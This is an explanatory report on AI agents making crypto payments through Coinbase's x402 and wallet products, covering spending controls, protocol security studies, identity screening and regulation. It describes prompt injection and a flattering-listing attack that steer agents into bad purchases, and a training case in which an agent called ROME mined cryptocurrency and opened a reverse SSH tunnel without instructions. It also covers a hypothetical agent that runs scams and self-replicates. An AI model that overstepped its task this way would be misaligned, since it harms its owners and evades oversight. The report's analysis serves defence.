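A spending cap can't separate good purchases from bad ones because it limits only the amount. Two $5 requests look the same to it, even if one seller sends a useful report and the other sends nonsense. Judging a purchase requires knowing what the owner wanted and what the seller will deliver. The AI model has to make that judgement, and it is the part of the system that an attacker misleads. Coinbase tells assistants that use Wallet MCP not to obey instructions in the responses they pay for, but this works only if the model follows the advice.

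A list of permitted recipients would have stopped the theft, provided that the attacker wasn't on it. But with such a list, the agent can no longer buy from unfamiliar sellers, which is what onchain payment is best at. Coinbase for Agents accepts this limit and lets its agents pay only the providers in a selected catalogue. An attacker therefore can't simply have the money sent to their own address, but could still push the agent into bad trades.

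Asking the owner to approve every payment would catch some thefts, but it doesn't suit tiny purchases. At Base's median payment of about 0.6 cents, spending $50 would take more than 8,000 approvals. Coinbase says that, for this reason, Wallet MCP's x402 payments are "better suited for larger purchases". People also approve things they shouldn't, as Starr and colleagues point out. They cite the $1.5 billion theft from the crypto exchange Bybit as evidence that relying on manual approvals leaves "critical gaps".

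Agents can also waste money even when no one is attacking them. When Coinbase tested how AI models place orders, it found that weaker models might choose the wrong product, such as a trade priced in dollars instead of USDC. In the same tests, Claude asked for confirmation in the chat before creating an order, while ChatGPT created it immediately. The owner's control therefore depends partly on which assistant they connect.

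### What security researchers found in x402

Three studies from 2026 describe faults in the payment protocol itself. These faults would remain even if every agent did exactly what its owner wanted, though sellers would bear most of the resulting losses.

In *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) got all five attacks to work. They made more than 25,000 payment requests on private blockchains and Base's public test network, and examined four live services and three open-source software kits that programmers use to add x402 to a service.

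Several attacks exploit the fact that a web server answers at once, while a blockchain takes a little longer to settle a payment. Some servers hand over the goods as soon as a facilitator has checked the signature. In up to 5.18 per cent of the tests with an honest facilitator, the payment then failed and the seller wasn't paid. Other servers didn't record that they had already accepted a payment, and one live service delivered 248 times for a single payment. A third weakness let web caches, which store copies of pages to speed up browsing, give paid content to people who hadn't paid.

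Two of the attacks can hurt the buyer. In one, an outsider triggers the payment before the proper facilitator does, so the buyer pays and the server refuses to deliver. The other matters more for an owner's control because it begins before the agent pays anyone. Li and colleagues wrote a flattering description for a service in a catalogue modelled on Coinbase's, and agents chose that service 71.8 per cent of the time. Spending caps offer little protection against this attack because the agent pays an ordinary price to a seller it chose for its flattering description.

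In *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Coinbase's official software kits and a live deployment by Thirdweb, a company that makes blockchain tools. The seller bears the loss in all five faults they describe, which they sorted by origin. A fault in the protocol affects everyone who follows the specification, a fault in a software kit affects the services built with it, and a deployment fault comes from a seller's own set-up.

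| Fault | What the buyer can do | Where it lies |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Pay for one item and take another at the same price | Protocol |
| Duplicate settlement | Obtain goods several times for one payment | Software kit |
| Overdrawn allowance | Use more of a metered service than the payment covers | Protocol |
| Failed settlement | Receive a service although the payment never completes | Deployment |
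| Hidden computing | Make an AI service do costly reasoning that its price leaves out | Deployment |

Substitution is possible because the buyer's signature doesn't cover the item. It is usually less serious than it sounds, since the seller still receives the right price, though for the wrong item. Hidden computing could cost sellers more. Many AI services charge for the text they return, but a buyer can word a request so that the model does much unseen work before giving a short answer. Ling and colleagues proved that no price based only on the visible answer can both be fair to honest buyers and limit this abuse. Their proposed defences cut the cost of reasoning per request by 47 per cent and added 2.8 per cent in overhead.

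In the broadest study, *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026), Jiang, Yu and colleagues compared x402 with three rivals: the Machine Payments Protocol, the Agentic Commerce Protocol and Google's Agent Payments Protocol. They encoded each protocol's rules in Tamarin, a program that searches for sequences of permitted steps that lead to a bad outcome. Across 86 cases, they reproduced 46 known or test results and found 40 new inconsistencies.

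The researchers' method suits the question of control because they did not assume that the agent was trustworthy. They allowed for it choosing the wrong service, changing the details or paying twice, whether through prompt injection or its own error. A protocol passed a test only if its rules kept the payment consistent with what the user had authorised. Rival protocols have problems too, so switching from x402 would not by itself give an owner control. The 40 inconsistencies are not evidence of 40 thefts, since most are results about a model of the rules. The researchers demonstrated ten of the inconsistencies in code or in step-by-step runs.

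All three teams told the affected developers and proposed repairs. Sellers can wait until a payment settles, record each payment before delivering, and tie it to one item. Ling and colleagues mention that Coinbase has begun to address the duplicate payments by adding a record of recent settlements for the Solana blockchain. Jiang and colleagues wrote that several issues were still being investigated or repaired, and they left out details that would help attackers.

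### AIXBT's loss and the case for keeping keys at Coinbase

In March 2025, a trading bot called AIXBT lost more than 55 ETH after someone got into its operators' dashboard and ordered transfers. According to Starr and colleagues, the bot "had no onchain safeguards", so it could send money anywhere unchecked. Coinbase's spending rules were evidently not in use.

Coinbase tells the story to sell those rules, and they could well have reduced the loss. If the intruder couldn't change the rules from the same dashboard, a cap would have limited each transfer, and a list of permitted recipients would have blocked transfers to an unlisted address. The case is also weak evidence about prompt injection, because the attacker took over the controls and didn't need to fool the AI.

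Starr and colleagues blame mismanaged keys and poor operating practices for much of the $2.2 billion in crypto stolen by mid-2025. The risk of mismanaged keys is Coinbase's best answer to doubts about leaving the key with the company, because a common alternative is to keep it in a file on the computer where the agent runs. Malware can copy the key from that file, and an agent that can read the file can be tricked into revealing it. The thief can then sign payments from another machine, bypassing any spending caps in the agent's own software.

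Coinbase's arrangement is clearly safer for most people than keeping the key on disk. But an owner can also keep the key on a separate device and approve larger payments by hand, or put only a few dollars in the agent's wallet. Limiting the balance works with any provider, and it matters because the customer bears the loss. Coinbase's terms for Coinbase for Agents make customers "solely responsible" for reviewing and authorising what their agents do, including trades the product lets an agent make without asking them.

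## Can anyone else identify or stop an agent that pays with crypto?

Under Coinbase's terms, customers are responsible for what their agents do, but this helps a cheated seller or the police only if someone knows who the customer is. An agent may pay from its owner's Coinbase exchange account, from an Agentic Wallet that someone opened with an email code, or with a key that the agent or its developer created without Coinbase.

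### Who knows the owner?

An agent connected through Coinbase for Agents uses the account of a customer who has passed Coinbase's KYC checks. Coinbase knows whose money it is, monitors the payments and can restrict the account, much as a bank could.

An Agentic Wallet requires only an email address and the code sent to that address. According to Coinbase's *Authenticating with the Agentic Wallet*, an agent that can read the inbox can enter the code itself. Circle allows the same for its own agent wallets. Entering the code therefore shows only that a person or program can read the inbox.

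The money in an Agentic Wallet may be easier to trace to the wallet's owner than the login is. According to Base, the user can buy USDC through Coinbase's Onramp service. A bank has normally identified the holder of the card that pays for it. Coinbase's *Onramp overview* describes an older version of the service that let any US resident with a debit card buy up to $500 of crypto a week as a guest. But the wallet can also receive USDC from any other address, so an owner who wants to stay unknown can avoid using a card.

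A developer can create a key with free software, without using Coinbase, and nobody then has a record of who controls it. Coinbase's *FAQ* for x402 names two suitable open-source libraries, viem and ethers. Coinbase's own wallets for programmers are less anonymous because they require a free account, but Coinbase doesn't require business verification.

| How the agent pays | Who is identified | Who can refuse a payment | Who can freeze the money |
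|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase for Agents | The customer, by Coinbase | Coinbase | Coinbase |
| Agentic Wallet | Nobody by name; Coinbase has an email address | Coinbase, before the payment reaches the blockchain | Circle, if the money is in USDC |
| A key made without Coinbase | Nobody | The seller, or the seller's facilitator | Circle, if the money is in USDC |

An x402 payment can also identify someone by accident. The request may include a web address, a description and a reason for the purchase. In *Hardening x402*, Stantchev (2026) warns that these can reveal names or email addresses to the seller and the facilitator. Stantchev tested a filter for personal data on 2,000 invented records, about 36 per cent of which contained such data. The filter was right about 97 per cent of the items it flagged, and its scores imply that it missed about one in six items of personal data. Because the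 records were invented, the test doesn't show how often real payments reveal who made them.

### What does KYT check?

KYT, or "know your transaction", is automatic screening of a payment and its addresses for signs of crime or sanctions. Coinbase's facilitator screens every x402 payment it handles, once when verifying the payment and again when settling it. Coinbase says the facilitator checks both the payer and the recipient against the sanctions lists of OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, and looks for other signs of risk. If the facilitator declines a payment, the buyer keeps the money and the seller doesn't deliver. Coinbase says Agentic Wallets have similar screening for transfers outside x402.

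None of this shows who is paying. Suppose a person under sanctions creates a new key and a friend sends $100 to its address. The address has no history and isn't on any list. Screening software can trace the $100 to the friend's wallet and may flag it if that wallet is linked to a known crime, but otherwise there is little for it to find. A bank that checked the person's passport against the sanctions list would have found their name.

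KYC has the opposite weakness, because a bank may have a customer's passport on file and still not notice that a payment is going to a ransomware gang. The two checks work best together. After a fraud, only KYC gives the victim the name of someone to sue.

In a filing to the European Banking Authority, Coinbase wrote that KYT lets firms "precisely and dynamically understand the risk posed by a counterparty", including one who uses a self-hosted wallet. That may be true for an address with years of transactions, but an hour-old address probably has too little history for the software to assess precisely. Privy, another wallet provider, claims less in *Sanctions screening for x402 payments*. It offers apps a way to block sanctioned recipients but calls itself "infrastructure, not a compliance program" and leaves each app to work out its own duties.

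### Can an agent avoid Coinbase's screening?

Yes, because x402 works without Coinbase's facilitator, and anyone can run another. Coinbase's *Facilitator* calls the service "optional but recommended", since sellers can also verify and settle payments themselves. Fireblocks' *x402 facilitator overview* offers open-source software for this purpose. Coinbase warns that sellers who don't use its facilitator become responsible for screening, but the protocol doesn't require them to screen. A private facilitator could also be stricter than Coinbase and demand full KYC.

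Coinbase's facilitator has handled more than 100 million payments, worth $28 million, on Base and Solana, according to the same Coinbase page. That is about half of TRM Labs' total for three blockchains, so if the two counts cover similar dates, roughly half the traffic did not go through Coinbase's facilitator. The seller chooses the facilitator, so an agent with its own key may face Coinbase's screening with some sellers but not others. The agent can also bypass x402 and send USDC directly to any address.

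Circle can still freeze an agent's USDC, whoever created the key. The USDC contract lets the company put an address on a deny list, which stops that address from sending or receiving the token. But Circle has to know the address, and it usually acts on a sanctions listing or a legal order, which takes time. The Senate Banking Committee published a letter to the Treasury criticising a 30-day requirement that concerns non-compliant stablecoin issuers, on the ground that Hamas and other illicit groups move their assets in a fraction of that time. An agent would need only seconds to move its USDC, and could also exchange it for ether, which has no issuer to freeze it.

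### Is compliance "built in" if wallets escape KYC?

Armstrong says know-your-customer (KYC) rules keep AI agents out of banks. FinTech Weekly, explaining his March 2026 post, wrote that wallets created without identity checks "have no such barrier". Three months later, Coinbase announced Coinbase for Agents and said "Compliance is also built in". It explained that its usual transaction monitoring and know-your-transaction (KYT) checks would apply.

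The two messages can both be true, but of different products. Coinbase for Agents has the fullest compliance because a human has already passed the identity check that agents supposedly can't pass. An agent with its own key avoids that check, and its payments get whatever screening the seller's facilitator does. The Agentic Wallet has Coinbase's screening but no identified owner. No customer gets both promises in full, and Coinbase's marketing would be clearer if it said which promise applies to which product.

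Coinbase's letters to regulators suggest how it would reconcile them. The Block's *‘Bad guys innovate, so must we,’ Coinbase tells Treasury in digital-asset crime* (2025) covers Coinbase's response to a Treasury consultation on detecting illicit activity. Coinbase argued that the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which requires American financial institutions to report suspicious transactions, exposes customers' data while doing little to stop criminals. It asked the Treasury to endorse KYT as more effective than bank reporting and to protect firms that use AI for monitoring.

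It also wanted the Treasury to accept decentralised IDs and zero-knowledge proofs for verifying customers. A decentralised ID is a digital credential that its holder controls, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An agent's owner could in principle prove to a seller that a regulated firm had checked their identity, without giving their name. That would suit x402 well, though The Block describes the proposal as applying to customers and doesn't mention agents.

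In November 2025, Coinbase urged the Treasury to keep non-financial software outside the rules for the GENIUS Act, the new US law on stablecoins, according to The Block's *Coinbase urges Treasury to keep GENIUS Act rules aligned with congressional intent* (2025). Its European filing argued that existing duties on regulated crypto firms deal adequately with self-hosted wallets. So Coinbase wants regulated firms to do the checking, with newer tools, and wants lawmakers to leave other software alone. This position is coherent, but it doesn't cover agents that never deal with a regulated firm. Coinbase doesn't seem to have published a policy on who should be identified behind such an agent.

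### Marino and Juels's objection

Marino, of Cambridge, and Juels, of Cornell Tech, argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) that the danger comes from having no bank involved. They are also concerned about smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that can hold crypto and pay it out automatically. Usually nobody can change or delete such a program once it is running, not even its author.

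Their running example is an agent whose owner tells it to increase its crypto holdings however it sees fit. The agent launches a smart contract that is really a pyramid scheme. They describe three kinds of harm that could follow:

- **Autonomy:** no bank or government can halt the scheme or reverse its payments. Even if the owner switches the agent off, the contract can go on taking money from new victims.
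- **Anonymity:** investigators see addresses and not names, so they may be unable to find the agent. They may not even know that an AI was responsible, which also makes it hard to tell how common such schemes are.
- **Automaticity:** a contract that pays out by itself lets strangers work for the agent without trusting it. In the example, the agent bets on the deaths of politicians and then posts a bounty for killing them.

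Marino and Juels think access to crypto should itself count as a dangerous capability, since an agent could use it to rent computers and run copies of itself. Researchers who test AI models for self-replication have already included setting up a Bitcoin wallet as a task.

The paper's real cases are much less dramatic. An agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone $100 and sent tokens worth $450,000. Another agent, AIXBT, lost about $100,000 in what the paper calls a command injection attack, although Coinbase's engineers say an intruder got into its dashboard. These incidents support the paper's point about irreversible payments. Neither agent hid from investigators or hired anybody, so the evidence for its points about anonymity and automaticity comes mostly from what human criminals have done with crypto.

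Before developers give an agent crypto, Marino and Juels want them to test whether it tends to build scams, disguise payments or buy on the dark web. They also propose research into spending limits, wallets that also require a human's signature, reversible transactions and kill switches for smart contracts. Stablecoin issuers, which can already freeze funds, could demand evidence that a human approved an unusual payment, such as a fingerprint or face scan on a phone.

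They would apply the restrictions only to agents, to keep the support of other crypto users. But they also argue that observers often can't tell an agent's address from a person's, so the restrictions would miss any agent that didn't declare itself unless someone first found a way to identify agents. Testing the models before release avoids this problem, and seems the most useful of their proposals for agents that might create their own keys.

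### The agent that mined crypto without instructions

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes Marino and Juels's remaining case. An Alibaba-affiliated team was training an AI agent called ROME to write software and do other tasks when Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers do calculations for a blockchain network in return for coins.

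The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred across several training runs, so they compared the firewall's timestamps with their records of the agent's actions. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent called tools and ran code. The agent had used some of the team's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. In another incident, it opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an outgoing connection that lets an outside computer get in past a firewall.

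None of the tasks asked for mining or tunnels. The team attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results and can also encourage unwanted ways of getting them. In response, it built training examples in which the agent faces a security trap and chooses a safe course.

The case is good evidence that an agent can turn to crypto without anyone suggesting it, but weak evidence about wallets. The team's account of the mining doesn't mention a wallet, recipient or amount, so it doesn't show that the agent earned, kept or spent any coins. Refusing the agent a Coinbase wallet would not have prevented the mining, which needs only computers and an address to receive the coins. The mining was caught by a firewall rather than a payment check, and the same firewall could have caught an agent using the processors for something unrelated to crypto.

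### Tracing, freezing and the comparison with banks

Marino and Juels concede that a public ledger can help investigators, because every payment stays visible. Researchers linked all of lnpay's wallets, for example, but didn't identify a person. Investigators usually get a name when the money reaches an exchange that has done know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

Freezing is similarly limited because it works only on a known address that still holds USDC. Marino and Juels note that stablecoins remain popular with money launderers even though they can be frozen. Still, agents that trade through an exchange or keep their money in dollar stablecoins are easier to stop than the paper's pyramid scheme suggests. The objection is strongest against an agent that holds its own key and uses assets nobody can freeze.

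Agents can also do harm with ordinary money. They can overdraw an account, run up a card bill or fall for a scam, and many agents moving deposits to earn better interest could strain a bank. Marino and Juels go too far when they claim that their three kinds of harm don't arise with ordinary currency, because a fraudster with a stolen identity can also conceal who they are when using a bank account. But the harm is easier to stop when a bank is involved, because it can close the account and sometimes recover the payment.

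### Who answers for an agent's payment?

As of September 2026, the law had no special rules for identifying or stopping AI agents that pay with crypto. In a 16 June discussion recorded in Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), participants said one problem was that, unless the law treats the software as a person, there is "no legally recognised framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent".

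*Agentic AI in Payments*, a September 2026 working paper from the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), argues that existing law can already allocate responsibility and that organisations remain responsible for the agents they deploy. GLEIF, which oversees a worldwide system of identity codes for companies, thinks the difficulty is proving who authorised what. Several of the roundtable's participants also thought the problem was less new than it looks, because the law has coped with automated trading.

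In the roundtable's example, a shopper tells an agent to spend at most £200, and the agent buys the product for £202. If the instruction is clear and the seller could have checked it, a dispute over the extra £2 is manageable. An instruction such as "find me the best price" leaves far more room for argument. Participants expected lawsuits soon, including some over agents that spend a great deal while faithfully pursuing what their users asked for.

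Congress was at an early stage too. *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026), published in June by the Office of Rep. Bill Foster, reproduces an exchange in which Foster asked what happens when an agent makes an unauthorised payment. Paige Pidano Paridon of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents banks, replied that people were only beginning to investigate such questions.

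Regulators were still working on related rules. a16z's *Request for Comment on Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), a letter dated 21 August, responds to a proposal from US financial agencies on how stablecoin issuers should identify customers. Such a rule would affect Circle, which issues USDC, but an agent that receives USDC from somebody else may never become Circle's customer. In Britain, the Treasury has signalled that new payments rules will cover agents, according to the roundtable's notes. Some participants worried that regulators would put the whole burden on banks and other licensed firms because regulators can't reach the software and protocols around those firms.

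### Tying an agent to a person or company

GLEIF proposes an "Agent Mandate Credential" that states whom an agent works for and what it may do. A company would prove its identity with a vLEI, a digitally verifiable version of the company's identity code, then sign the credential and give it to its agent. A seller could check the signatures before accepting payment, and the company could revoke the credential if the agent misbehaved. GLEIF would benefit if its codes became the standard, but the proposal addresses the gap that KYT leaves by connecting a payment to someone accountable for it.

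Card and technology companies are building related systems. GLEIF lists Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, Mastercard's Verifiable Intent and Google's Agent Payments Protocol. Roundtable participants suggested registries of verified agents. They expected merchants to have more say than consumers over which agents could buy, giving large merchants considerable power. Some thought the identity question was a distraction, since an agent is software and somebody owns the machine it runs on.

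GLEIF admits that credentials could be awkward to manage. Agents may work in groups and exist only for a single small task, so their owners might have to issue and revoke permissions constantly. Having an outside body check each agent would be slow, and for a 14-cent report the check could cost more than the purchase. A company could avoid much of this by proving its identity once and signing its agents' mandates itself. Sellers would still have to require those mandates, and they have little reason to if they are willing to accept such small payments from unidentified buyers.
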